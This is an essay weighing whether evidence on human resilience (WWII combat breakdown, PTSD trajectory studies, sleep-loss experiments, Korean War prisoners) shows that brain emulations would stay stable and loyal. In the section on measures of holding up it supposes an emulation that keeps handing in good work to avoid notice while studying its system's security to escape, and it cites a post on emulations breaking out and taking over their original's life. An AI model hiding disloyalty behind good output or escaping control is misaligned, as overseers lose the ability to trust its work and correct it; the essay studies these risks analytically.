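# Does human resilience under hardship show that conscious brain emulations would stay stable and loyal?

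## Brain emulations, the fear of breakdown and the reply from human resilience

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that person thinks and acts. To make one, researchers would record the brain at work, map its cells and connections after death, and write a program that processes signals the way the brain did. Futurists and novelists have discussed the idea for decades, often calling it mind uploading. Some plans for safe artificial intelligence also include emulations, because some people would rather give dangerous research to copies of humans than to machines with unfamiliar minds. Critics of those plans think an emulation would break down or turn on the people who run it.

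One reply to the critics appeals to human resilience. Some soldiers, prisoners and overworked doctors have stayed competent and kept their promises through terrible periods of their lives. Perhaps an emulation of the right sort of person (a volunteer who knew what was coming and agreed to it) would do the same. Whether that follows depends partly on what an emulation would be, and nobody has built one yet.

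### What counts as an emulation, and how far the work has come

The word "emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation". Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation if it matches them through the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model that has learned from somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

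There are no records of how any person behaved as software. So an imitation of a person, even one that is convincing in ordinary conversation, gives little basis for predicting what that person would do as software. That prediction requires a copy of what causes the person's behavior.

Zanichelli and colleagues also list what a model needs to count as even a minimal emulation: a complete and verified wiring map, diverse cell types, neurons modelled in several compartments, interacting systems of chemical signalling, very fine timing, and neurons from roughly the whole body. The list includes full plasticity, meaning that connections change, grow and disappear with experience. Fidelity, meaning how closely an emulation reproduces the workings of the original brain, is measured separately, so a model could meet all these requirements and still be a poor likeness.

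The plasticity an emulation needs to learn a job also allows bad experiences to traumatise it, wear it down or corrupt it. None of this could happen to a model that never changes.

The best-known attempt at brain emulation so far is of a fruit fly. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to its food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the loop that controls the fly. Sugar on a leg or dust on an antenna activates the matching sensory neurons in a model of the fly's central brain, which has about 140,000 simplified neurons and some 50 million connections. The model runs for 15 milliseconds. A program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons (the cells that carry commands from brain to body) and turns it into instructions such as "walk" or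 "turn". The virtual body moves, its surroundings change, and the loop starts again.

Eon's developers write that internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes are "largely missing", and that they chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. M2now's *Flies In The Machine* explains that without rules for plasticity, the fly cannot form long-term memories. It therefore cannot accumulate the effects of prolonged hardship.

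Eon's virtual fly may not be a close copy of a fly. The company's chief executive announced an upload, but *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* (2026) objects that the virtual body could already walk and groom before anyone attached a brain to it, so a short script with rules for dust and sugar would have produced much the same video. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made the same point with an experiment in which her team connected a model of a nematode worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body, trained the combination, and got it to walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded to the magazine that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

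Brain maps keep improving. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. It has more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system and developers are using it* (2026), and hobbyists soon had it playing video games. Some onlookers worried that the hobbyists were torturing it. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. The wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells. Running a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact wiring map is still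 a research problem.

Work on human brains is far behind that. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show individual connections is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully checked neurons among its roughly 16,000 cells. They estimate that an entire human brain would require at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) of storage. Researchers quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* expect even the mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years. One of them, Davy Deng, points out that scientists have long had the complete wiring of a one-millimetre worm but still haven't managed to emulate its brain activity.

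In November 2026, Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, a name that could mislead. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team will spend five years collecting about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people and will train an AI model on it. Functional MRI, one of the team's two methods, cannot pick out single neurons, so Zanichelli and colleagues give it little space. In their terms, the twin will be a simulation, however well it predicts brain activity.

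No human brain emulation exists, so nobody can test how one would cope. For now, the evidence has to come from people.

### Why trust and suffering come together

Anna Salamon argued for emulations anyway in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means machines with research abilities like those of their human designers.) Salamon's argument was that an intelligent system with goals will rearrange the world to suit them, and that most of the enormous range of possible goals leave no room for humans. An emulation, by contrast, is a copy of a specific person, with that person's behaviour and aims, which makes it a "relatively known quantity". Salamon hedged the claim that emulations care about keeping humans around with a "maybe", and the slide for the downside showed soldiers marching.

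If emulated minds are more or less human, people can design many of the safety measures before the technology arrives. Fast emulations would also allow more time for this work. If a developer were four years ahead of its rivals and could run emulations a thousand times faster than real time, its emulated researchers would experience four thousand years in which to work out careful precautions. The developer could also test an emulation in a role, restart it from a saved state, and test it again. Salamon compared the possibilities for control to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know when a guard is watching, and acknowledged that moral objections might rule out such measures.

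Salamon saw emulations as an intermediate step. Emulated researchers would go on to build AGI, and the hope is that they would do it more safely. This is a lot to ask of anybody, because the emulations must do first-rate research for a very long time, under close control and in surroundings unlike any that humans have known, and still want what the rest of us want at the end.

The hope that emulations would stay stable and loyal rests on fidelity. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* states that if a model faithfully recreates the brain's causal mechanisms down to the necessary level, its behaviour is "trustworthy by construction". This guarantees that the copy will behave as the original would have behaved, which is reassuring if the original is an honest and patient person. But if the original would have broken down after six months alone, so would a perfect copy, and a more accurate emulation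 would be more certain to do so.

Pain, fear, boredom and loneliness help cause what people do, so an emulation faithful enough to run the same causes will also contain something that functions like each of them. Researchers at the McGovern Institute disagree about whether such an emulation would be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Ila Fiete thinks moving consciousness to a machine could be possible. Caitlin Lienkaemper grants that a detailed enough simulation might in theory be conscious, but doubts that anyone could measure it. Alan Jasanoff thinks even a complete map of the neurons would not easily explain why we feel anything. He also asks what would give an emulated life a purpose, and how a virtual mind could escape the virtual equivalents of suffering and death.

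If an engineer deleted whatever produces despair, hoping to remove the suffering but keep the trust, the result would be a new kind of mind with no track record. The whole attraction of emulations was that they have one. Salamon made a similar remark about enhancement, that the brains can quickly become inhuman once people start editing them.

If Jasanoff's doubts are right and emulations feel nothing, most of the moral problem would disappear, but the safety problem would remain. A faithful copy of an exhausted, resentful person would make the same mistakes and the same plans as that person, even if it felt nothing.

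### Hanson's workers and Dourado's prediction of madness

The economist Robin Hanson thinks emulations would make excellent employees, and wrote a book, *The Age of Em*, about a society of them ("em" is his word for an emulation). In the scenario he outlines in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), emulations take over nearly all work, and humans retire on their investments. Most workers are copies of "the best few hundred humans" and are near middle age, when people are most productive. They typically run at a thousand times human speed. There are so many emulations that wages barely cover the cost of existing. Most are temporary copies that last a few hours before they end or retire. The rest work for perhaps a century of subjective time and then retire to a slower speed.

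Hanson says he is describing this world, not recommending it. His forecast still depends on a psychological assumption, because such an economy could run only if a few hundred human minds stayed good at their jobs through a hundred years of lived time on subsistence pay.

In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, Dourado, a former student of Hanson's, argues that emulations would not last nearly that long. Human brains evolved among Stone Age foragers, and culture has since changed much faster than physiology. The physiology of emulations would not evolve at all. Dourado argues that people are already badly suited to desks, indoor light and a diet of grain and sugar, and cites as a symptom that fifteen percent of people in rich countries are severely depressed. Emulations would have little to fear from cancer or heart disease because they have no physical bodies, so health for them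 means mental health. Dourado also argues that moving from an office to a disembodied existence would be a far bigger change than moving from the savanna to an office.

Dourado thinks the obvious remedy, giving the emulation the signals that a brain would get from sunlight, exercise and a Stone Age diet, would help a little. But for every factor the designers control, there may be thousands they have never thought of. Dourado therefore concludes that emulations "will almost certainly go insane", and do so fast. Dourado accepts that copying a mind may be technically feasible, but expects the result to be a person losing their mind, and doubts that later attempts, if anyone permitted them, would go much better.

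Dourado has a point, because nobody knows everything a brain needs from its surroundings, so an emulation's designers could leave something out. But the example is weak support for "almost certainly". If fifteen percent of people in rich countries are severely depressed, eighty-five percent are not, even though Dourado thinks their environment is already far from the one that shaped them. The comparison between savanna and office is evidence that a big change of surroundings makes some people ill, but it gives no reason to think that an even bigger change would make everybody ill, unless minds in general fail past some threshold. Dourado does not say where that threshold lies. The argument also relies partly on the emulation being "disembodied", but Eon gave even its fly a body, and a serious human emulation would presumably have a better one.

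In *How Culturally Plastic?*, Hanson answers a related objection, that people would never accept the habits he describes, by pointing to past cultural change. Farming brought marriage, property, war and inequality, and went against nearly everything foragers valued. A subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago would have been appalled by skyscrapers, mass schooling, weak religion and large organisations full of rules and ranks. Yet tens of thousands of years were enough to produce farming cultures, and a few centuries were enough for industrial ones. Hanson argues that the age of emulations would contain thousands of years of subjective experience, so its culture would have time to adjust too.

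Hanson was answering two reviewers of the book there. Steven Poole had argued that people would regard destructive scanning as murder, and Peter McCluskey had doubted that societies would permit the scanning of children. As an answer to them the history is pretty good. As an answer to Dourado it mostly misses, because Dourado had already granted that culture changes fast and was talking about the organ underneath. (It does help a bit. The same organ got through both of the earlier transitions, and people with roughly forager brains do now run airports.)

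The history is also limited as evidence because new cultures won out through variation and selection over many generations, and many people did badly along the way. A safety plan like Salamon's depends on the first emulations, who would have no culture already adapted to their situation. A new way of life can also prevail over older values while most of the people living it are miserable.

### An emulation with reasons to rebel

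The worry about emulations is that they might become disloyal, as well as go mad. The 2025 post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* defends emulations, but it is a more useful source on how they might go wrong than much of what their critics write, because its author has no wish to exaggerate. The post presents emulation as an example of a more capable mind staying reliably on the side of a less capable one. If somebody's brain were scanned and the copy run faster, the copy would be more able than the original and would still care about the original's life, family and projects. The author is confident that a typical emulation would care "at least a little bit" about its original, provided that its basic needs were met, such as a comfortable virtual environment and secure hardware to run on, but thinks that only some people's emulations would be almost perfectly loyal.

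The author allows for some exceptions. If the original made the emulation work constantly for no reward, it might try to break out and take over the original's life, which it would remember as its own. Running an emulation ten thousand times faster than everything around it could drive it insane. Torture could probably turn an emulation against its original in essentially all cases. The author regards these as mistakes that a basically competent scheme would avoid. The author also expects an emulation to drift slowly away from its original's way of thinking unless somebody takes measures against it.

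The exceptions are unusual only if nobody has a motive to create them. One commenter under the post fears that people will run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they like to them without being detected. People have often abused such unequal power in the past. Hanson forecasts that competition alone, without any malice, would push emulations' wages down to the cost of existing. That is not slavery, but it is not very far from constant work for no reward.

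The positive evidence is also thin. It is largely the author's report that they would not exploit their own copy, and would not scheme if they were the copy. They half-seriously practise for the situation by not squashing bugs. The report may well be true, but people are often wrong about how they will behave under pressure they have never felt, and the author is making this prediction in comfort. What people have done under real pressure should be a better guide.

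### The resilience claim in four steps

Resilience, in the sense that matters here, means staying at, or soon returning to, healthy functioning during or after severe hardship. The argument from human resilience to stable emulations goes like this:

1. A faithful emulation keeps the dispositions of the person it copies.
2. Suitable people mostly hold up under great hardship.
3. An emulation's conditions are no worse than such hardship in the ways that matter.
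4. So an emulation of a suitable person would probably hold up.

A faithful emulation would keep a person's dispositions almost by definition, but it is uncertain whether anyone will build a faithful one. An early emulation with many small errors might resemble the volunteer after a head injury more than the healthy volunteer. In that case, the volunteer's record of calm would be poor evidence that the emulation would stay calm.

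Whether suitable people hold up is an empirical question about human beings, and psychologists and historians have studied it. The claim that they mostly do is useful only if someone can identify suitable people beforehand. If "suitable" just means "the ones who turned out fine", the claim is true by definition. The word "mostly" also matters, because if nine in ten people come through an ordeal, that is an excellent result for a battalion but less reassuring for a project that plans to make a million copies of one person.

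The argument depends most on the comparison between the conditions emulations would face and those humans have endured, yet this comparison has the least support. Nobody has a list of which similarities and differences matter. The comparison would have to account for all of Dourado's thousands of unconsidered factors, and for several things no human has gone through, such as being reset to an earlier state by one's keepers.

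The human evidence can therefore count more strongly against the claim than for it. If carefully chosen people fell apart under fairly modest hardship, the claim would be in serious doubt, since an emulation's life will hardly be easier on the mind than an ordinary job. If they endure a great deal, that answers the objection that human minds are too delicate for large departures from normal life, but it supports the conclusion about emulations only as far as the conditions are alike.

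### Three measures of holding up

"Holding up" is also ambiguous, and people who argue about emulations often mean different things by it. It can mean that the person suffers little and develops no disorder (wellbeing), that they still do their work well (competence), or that they keep their commitments to those who rely on them (loyalty).

Suppose the emulation from the 2025 post, whose original makes it work without pause or pay, decides to escape. It keeps handing in good work, because bad work would attract attention, while it studies the security of the system it runs on. It is still competent, and its plan depends on that competence, but it is no longer loyal. Its wellbeing probably declined first, which led to its disloyalty and its decision to escape. Someone who checked only the quality of its output would conclude that it was coping well.

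Dourado predicts that an emulation's wellbeing would collapse and that its competence would go too. This would be horrible for the emulation and would disappoint anyone hoping for cheap labour, but it is a fairly mild safety problem, since nobody would put a mind that had visibly lost its reason in charge of anything. Hanson's economy requires competence above all, while Salamon's plan requires both competence and loyalty for a very long time. That plan could in principle succeed even if the emulations were wretched throughout, which is one of the better reasons for the moral objections Salamon mentioned.

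People too can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so evidence about one does not settle the others. A count of psychiatric diagnoses among former prisoners is evidence about their wellbeing, but it does not establish whether they gave anything away under interrogation or could have done a day's difficult work in prison.

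## Soldiers in prolonged combat

Armies have a practical reason to find out how long people last under extreme hardship. The US Army entered the Second World War believing that only weak or neurotic men broke down, and that psychiatrists could screen them out. It then had, on average, one diagnosed psychiatric casualty for every four men wounded, according to David Marlowe's *World War II*, a chapter on the history of combat stress. By the end of the war, Army doctors had come to believe that anyone would break down if he stayed on the front line long enough. Two papers from 1946 gave estimates of how long that was.

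### Sixty days, 88 days, 214 days

In *Combat Neuroses* (1946), Roy Swank and Walter Marchand, two Army doctors, described the decline of infantrymen in Normandy as a curve. New soldiers were frightened and clumsy. Those who survived the first days learned which sounds meant danger and reached their peak efficiency, which lasted until about the thirtieth day. After that they developed a fatigue that a night's sleep did not cure. They became overconfident, then jumpy, and finally dull and apathetic. The National WWII Museum's *WWII Post-Traumatic Stress* gives a similar timetable for Normandy, with effectiveness falling after 30 days and a near-vegetative state after 45.

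Swank and Marchand are also the source of the famous statistic that 98 percent of surviving soldiers had become psychiatric casualties after sixty days of continuous combat. Popular histories still repeat it. Duane Schultz, for example, prints it beside estimates of 200 to 240 days and of 400 days, and the three figures can hardly all measure the same thing.

The 98 percent figure deserves some suspicion because Swank and Marchand were describing men who had reached doctors as patients. They did not follow a battalion from the landing to day sixty and count who was still fit. A doctor who sees mostly breakdown cases can learn a lot about how breakdown proceeds, but not much about how many people escape it.

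John Appel, a psychiatrist in the Surgeon General's office, and the statistician Gilbert Beebe had better data. Appel's American Heritage memoir, *Serving as a Psychiatrist in World War II*, written more than fifty years later, gives three different figures. An Army-wide reporting system showed that the average soldier in the North African theatre had broken down by 88 days of combat. A survey of medical and line officers produced the range of 200 to 240 days, and the officers agreed that by then even a man who had not broken down was ineffective, because he was so jittery and cautious that he demoralised the newer men. Appel and Beebe calculated from casualty rates in the Mediterranean that every man had broken down by 214 days, leaving aside those already lost to death, wounds or sickness.

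All three figures count total days in combat, excluding periods of rest. *Traditional Warfare Combat Stress Casualties*, Franklin Jones's chapter in a US Army textbook, defines a combat day as a day when enemy action kills or wounds at least one soldier per company.

The words "leaving aside" matter because almost none of a regiment's original soldiers were left to reach day 214. By Appel's account, a regiment had lost half its original strength to death, wounds and capture after 120 days of combat, and 90 percent after 200.

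An invented example shows how this affects the statistics. Suppose that in every twenty days of combat a battalion loses 30 percent of the men still present to death, wounds and sickness, and another 10 percent to breakdown. After 200 days almost no one is left, and about a quarter of the original members have broken down. If breakdown had been the only cause of loss, ten rounds of losing 10 percent would have left 35 percent of the men, so 65 percent would have broken down. That 65 percent is hypothetical, and it assumes that the men lost to other causes would have broken down at the same rate as those who stayed. Appel and Beebe's 214 days is the same kind of figure. It is reasonable to calculate it when deciding how long a tour of duty should be, but it does not mean that the Army saw every infantryman break down.

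The British estimated that their riflemen in Italy lasted about 400 combat days, roughly twice as long as the Americans, not counting rest days. They attributed the difference to more frequent relief. British units left the line for a four-day rest after twelve days or less, while American soldiers usually stayed for 20 to 30 days and occasionally for 80. This was not an experiment, and the two armies differed in other ways, but such a large difference is evidence against the idea that each man arrives with a fixed stock of endurance.

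Breakdown was also often temporary. The National WWII Museum reports that 50 to 70 percent of men with combat exhaustion were back in combat within three days, after treatment near the front. Appel thought that men who broke down before about 200 days could usually return, but that a man who was worn out by then was permanently unfit for combat. Yet Appel adds that later studies found these same men functioning normally in civilian life.

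Appel blamed hopelessness as well as shellfire. Regulations sent infantrymen to the front with no end date, so the only ways out were death, injury or the end of the war. Appel and Beebe therefore recommended a tour of 180 combat days. Appel recalled that the Army adopted a limited tour for the final campaigns. But according to Literary Hub's *On the Terrible Toll of the Last Bloody Year of WWII*, commanders agreed with the idea, but replacements were too few and came too late in the war to change rotation much.

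### Does everybody have a breaking point?

Appel and Beebe wrote that psychiatric casualties were "as inevitable as gunshot and shrapnel wounds". The Army turned this idea into an official slogan, "Every Man Has His Breaking Point".

Marlowe agrees that brave and healthy men broke down in the war, but argues that the slogan caught on partly for other reasons. The eugenics movement had given theories of inborn weakness a bad name, and a democracy at war did not want to tell decorated soldiers that they were defective. People therefore accepted the idea that all men were about equally breakable partly because of the evidence and partly because it was convenient.

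Psychological casualties among units in equivalent combat ranged from 3 to 54 percent, according to Marlowe, so breakdown depended on more than exposure to fighting. The 442nd Regimental Combat Team, whose soldiers were mostly Japanese American, had almost no psychological casualties throughout its campaigns in Italy and Germany. The 43rd Division, which had poor morale and bad leadership, lost almost a tenth of its men to psychological breakdown on New Georgia in the Pacific, and the companies that evacuated the most men were those that had evacuated the most leaders. Herbert Spiegel, a psychiatrist whom the Army sent to Tunisia, had already concluded that soldiers kept going mainly out of regard for their comrades and for officers who led them well.

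Differences in diagnosis probably explain some of this variation. In the Rangers and airborne divisions, which prized mental toughness, breakdown tended to appear as physical symptoms with no physical cause. The German army banned the idea of psychological breakdown and often punished breakdown with death, so its doctors diagnosed bodily illnesses instead. A low count of psychiatric casualties can therefore mean that a unit held up well, or that its members developed physical symptoms instead. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain all of a range as wide as 3 to 54 percent.

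Jones and Ironside (2010), in *Battle Exhaustion*, used British psychiatric records from Normandy to find out which troops were most vulnerable. That question would have little point if practically everyone had collapsed by day sixty.

The wartime finding that has held up best is that the effects of hardship accumulate. Vineberg (1965), in *Human Factors in Tactical Nuclear Combat*, reviewed the evidence for the Army to estimate how soldiers would behave in a nuclear battle. He judged that the most important cause of psychiatric casualties was cumulative stress, which depends on both the length and the intensity of the fighting. Fatigue and isolation made it worse. Kubala and Warnick (1979), in *A Review of Selected Literature on Stresses Affecting Soldiers in Combat*, likewise found that exhaustion was consistently associated with time in combat and with frustration at having nothing useful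 to do. But Vineberg also concluded that people generally hold up "remarkably well" under the severest stress. He saw no conflict between the two conclusions, and they are compatible because hardship can wear everyone down yet end before most people break down.

These counts do not measure loyalty. Kubala and Warnick describe psychiatric casualties as a major problem in the Second World War and a comparatively minor one in Vietnam. But Jones lists drug use, deliberately skipping malaria pills, refusing to fight, and assassinating superiors as typical problems in unpopular, low-intensity wars. Jones attributes such misconduct largely to stress, but it is a different kind of failure from the shaking and stupor that Appel saw near Monte Cassino, and it may be worse for anyone relying on the soldiers.

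### How most deployed soldiers fare

The wartime researchers studied breakdown first and then broadened their work. Bonanno and Mancini (2012) criticize trauma research for long relying on two approaches, counting diagnoses and comparing average levels of functioning, which both hide how differently individuals respond. A small drop in average functioning after a war could mean that everybody feels slightly worse, or that most people feel the same and a few feel terrible. They recommend trajectory studies, which follow people over time and group them by how their symptoms change.

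The commentary *Resilience and Other Reactions to Military Deployment* cites the best-known military example, in which Bonanno and colleagues found that 83 percent of American personnel had few symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) before and after deployment. The data came from the Millennium Cohort Study, which began surveying a random sample of the US military in 2001, just before the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. About 36 percent of those invited took part. The analysis covered 3,393 people who deployed once and 4,394 who deployed more than once. They all completed three questionnaires, on average 2.7 years apart. Each questionnaire included a checklist of 17 PTSD symptoms, with a total score from 17 to 85.

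To sort people, the researchers fitted a statistical model, which assumes that the sample is a mixture of a few hidden groups. Each group has its own typical starting level and its own typical rate of change. A person's score is then roughly

score at time t = (group's starting level + personal difference) + (group's slope + personal difference) × t + noise.

A computer finds the levels, slopes and group sizes that best fit everyone's answers, and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group. The researchers repeat this with one group, two groups and so on, then choose among the results using both their own judgement about which groups make sense and fit statistics that penalise extra groups. They look at the curves and name them only at the end, calling the group whose symptoms start low and stay low "resilient".

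| Course of PTSD symptoms | One deployment | Several deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Low before and after | 83.1% | 84.9% |
| Low before, worse after | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Moderate before, then improving | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| High before | 2.2% (stayed high) | 2.2% (improved) |

People who deployed several times did slightly better than people who deployed once, the opposite of what we would expect if deployments simply wore people down. The most likely explanation is selection, since people who came home unwell were less likely to deploy again. But more combat experience raised the odds of getting worse, as Appel and Beebe would have expected. Researchers scored combat experience from 0 to 5, based on whether a person had seen things such as a death or maimed soldiers. Among those who deployed several times, each extra point multiplied the odds of being in the worsening group rather than the resilient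 one by 1.71, so the odds were nearly fifteen times as high at a score of 5 as at 0.

With nearly three years between questionnaires, a soldier could break down and recover unnoticed. *Latent Trajectories of Trauma Symptoms and Resilience* (Andersen, Karstoft and colleagues, 2014) assessed 743 Danish soldiers six times, from before their deployment to Afghanistan in 2009 until two and a half years after it, and 78 percent had minimal symptoms throughout. So the resilient majority is probably not a result of the long gaps between questionnaires, though even six assessments could miss symptoms that lasted only two weeks.

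Newer studies show a similar pattern, with somewhat smaller resilient majorities. *Symptoms of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Among Japanese Peacekeepers Deployed in South Sudan* (2024) followed nearly 3,000 peacekeepers for 78 months. The resilient group made up 72.3 percent. Another 16.2 percent had symptoms at first and recovered, 6.1 percent had symptoms that eased but did not go away, and 5.3 percent started well and got worse. Only about 4 percent ever passed the threshold for probable PTSD, so most peacekeepers outside the resilient group were not clinically ill either.

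### How firm is the resilient majority?

In 2018 Isaac Galatzer-Levy, Sandy Huang and Bonanno reviewed 54 trajectory studies of many kinds of potential trauma and found that on average about two thirds of people followed the resilient course. Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar had already argued that such figures depended heavily on the method used.

Their objection concerns the "personal differences" in the formula above. In many studies, researchers had assumed that members of a group change at the same rate, and that every group varies equally around its typical curve. These assumptions make the model easier to fit, but they also affect who counts as resilient. If the resilient group must be as broad as the others, it includes people who fared less steadily than the label implies. Infurna and Luthar reanalysed German survey data on life satisfaction around bereavement, divorce and unemployment.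 Most people looked resilient under the usual assumptions, but the resilient share fell sharply under looser ones.

They also objected to measuring a single outcome. In another study of people who had lost a spouse, they looked at five outcomes, including health and everyday mood as well as life satisfaction. Fewer than one in ten people did well on all five.

Bonanno and Galatzer-Levy replied that less constrained models are harder to estimate reliably and can produce groups that mean little. They also argued that resilient majorities appear across many events, samples and methods. The statistical dispute is over which assumptions are reasonable for a given set of data, and neither side can settle that in general.

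For American soldiers with several deployments, the researchers let individuals in the same group differ in both starting level and rate of change, and the resilient group still came to 84.9 percent. That answers part of the criticism, but choosing four groups still required judgement. Most of the fit statistics kept improving with a fifth group, which the researchers rejected because it was tiny and the fuller five-group model did not converge. One of the tests did not clearly favour four groups over three. Since the disagreement was about how to divide the smaller groups, it is unlikely to have changed the 83 percent much.

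The complaint about single outcomes is harder to dismiss. Bonanno's team measured only post-traumatic stress and accepted that they might have missed other kinds of dysfunction. A soldier could score low for PTSD while drinking heavily, sleeping badly and losing a marriage. Researchers have begun to address this. *Longitudinal trajectories of comorbid PTSD and depression symptoms among U.S. service members*, for instance, follows both conditions in the same cohort. On the other hand, plenty of people who have suffered no trauma would fail a test that required good results on five measures at once. The evidence suggests that most deployed soldiers avoid lasting post-traumatic stress, which is a narrower claim than that most of them are fine.

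### Elite officers after 53 hours

Trajectory studies don't report how well people did their jobs. Lieberman, Bathalon and colleagues (2005) tested this directly in *Severe decrements in cognition function and mood induced by sleep loss, heat*, using a training exercise meant to resemble combat. Over 53 hours, 31 officers from an elite US Army unit worked in the heat with little food, slept about three hours in total and lost around four kilograms each, most of it water.

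Every mental ability the researchers tested got markedly worse. The officers reacted more slowly and missed more signals in a vigilance test, and their memory and logical reasoning declined. They also became more tired, confused, tense and depressed. In a companion paper, *The fog of war*, Lieberman's team compared the officers with younger volunteers trying to qualify for the Navy SEALs and found that both groups declined in the same ways. The declines were larger than alcohol or sedating drugs typically cause, and the team expected real combat to cause even larger ones.

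The participants were highly selected. The Army officers were Rangers with an average of nine years' service. Kubala and Warnick warn that people who volunteer for stress research probably tolerate stress better than others, so experiments on them underestimate its effect on everybody else. That selection makes the result stronger evidence here, because the argument from resilience is also about chosen volunteers.

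The exercise combined several hardships, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Lack of sleep probably contributed most. A recent review, *Understanding stressors in combination*, cites research from survival training in which having no sleep harmed thinking more than having no food.

### Why both bodies of evidence can be right

The Army's doctors in 1946 and Bonanno's team in 2012 studied different people, which is why the first seem to have found that everybody breaks and the second that hardly anybody does. The National WWII Museum estimates that only about a million American service members, one in sixteen, saw sustained combat in the Second World War, and that more than half a million suffered a psychiatric collapse because of combat. That is a little over 3 percent of everyone in uniform, but it could be as high as half of those in sustained combat. A survey of the whole wartime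 military might well have correctly found that a large majority were resilient.

The Millennium Cohort likewise samples the whole military, including sailors, air crews and clerks as well as infantry. Many of its members deployed without seeing much fighting. Donoho, Bonanno and colleagues (2017) list failure to account for combat-related trauma as a weakness of earlier trajectory research. The score for combat experience helps, but it counts kinds of experience, not days of combat, so it can't be used to tell what happens to a rifleman on day 150.

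The modern soldiers also knew roughly when they would go home, unlike Appel's infantrymen, many of whom stayed on the front line for weeks at a time. Bonanno and Diminich (2013) distinguish resilience to a single shock, where people barely deviate from their normal lives, from resilience that emerges gradually under chronic adversity. Months on the front line are much closer to chronic adversity, so a high rate of recovery from single shocks is weak evidence of how soldiers cope with them.

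The studies also differ in when they measured people. Appel and Beebe wanted to know whether a man could fight that day. The Millennium questionnaire covered symptoms in the past month, often long after the person had come home. A man who became useless under fire after seven months, left the line, and lived normally from then on would be a psychiatric casualty in Appel's records, but he could easily be classed as resilient in a trajectory study with widely spaced questionnaires. Similarly, one of Lieberman's officers could be unfit to make an important decision at hour fifty and have good mental health a year later.

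The evidence from soldiers is good support for the premise that suitable people mostly hold up under great hardship, at least in their lasting wellbeing and when the hardship comes with relief and an end date. It weakens the premise for hardship that continues for months without a break. Competence declines much sooner, since even picked volunteers lost much of their mental sharpness in a little over two days with almost no sleep.

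## American and Israeli prisoners of war

The soldier studies covered symptoms and fitness to fight but barely covered loyalty. Prisoners of war are a better test of it because their captors usually want something from them, such as a confession or a radio broadcast. Researchers also followed some groups for decades after release, so we can check separately whether the men kept their commitments and whether they stayed well.

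Most of the Americans held in the Korean War cooperated with their captors in some way, and almost all of them then went home. The Americans held in North Vietnam are famous for resisting, though many of them also signed statements under torture. Egypt and Syria freed the Israelis they captured in 1973 within about eight months, but many of those prisoners were doing worse thirty years after their release than they had been after eighteen.

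### Pressure by small steps in Korea

Edgar Schein, a psychologist then serving in the US Army, interviewed prisoners as they came home in 1953 and described the camps in a 1956 paper. Prisoners reached the permanent camps weak from hunger, cold and long marches, and many had died on the way. The Chinese staff then broke up the groups that prisoners might have relied on. They moved officers and sergeants elsewhere, separated prisoners by race and nationality, recruited informers, and withheld mail. Lectures on communism took up hours of the day, and squads had to discuss each one and reach the approved conclusion. Cooperative prisoners got better food, medicine or cigarettes.

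The demands started small, according to Global Dashboard, a blog that recounts Schein's work. A prisoner usually began by admitting that America had faults, which is hard to deny. He then wrote and signed a list of them, and after that he shared it with a discussion group or on the radio. By Schein's account, only a few men avoided collaboration altogether. Most did things "which seemed to them trivial" but which the Chinese could use.

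Captured airmen faced a harsher version, because China wanted them to confess that the United States was waging germ warfare. Albert Biderman, a sociologist working for the Air Force, studied the 235 airmen whom China returned. About half of them had experienced attempts to get false confessions. In *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions* (1957), he sorted the methods into eight types: isolation, control over everything the prisoner saw and heard, exhaustion, threats, occasional kindness, displays of total power, humiliation, and the enforcement of petty rules.

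Nothing on Biderman's list is mysterious, but newspapers called the methods brainwashing, and some scientists looked for a mechanism, such as Pavlovian conditioning, that would make people comply involuntarily. In *Coercive Persuasion*, a study of American civilians in Chinese prisons, Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) complained that this search overlooked what happened to prisoners. The disagreement affects what "loyalty" can mean. Conditioning that installed new convictions would permanently erase a prisoner's old commitments, but those commitments might outlast the pressure if he complied because he was hungry and isolated.

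### How many collaborated

The journalist Eugene Kinkead popularised the estimate that one American prisoner in three had collaborated in some way. Julius Segal, who studied the returned soldiers for the Army, concluded that 15 percent had cooperated unduly. By the stricter standard that every prisoner had a duty to resist actively throughout his captivity, 95 percent failed. These figures describe the same camps, so the collaboration rate depends mostly on what counts as collaboration.

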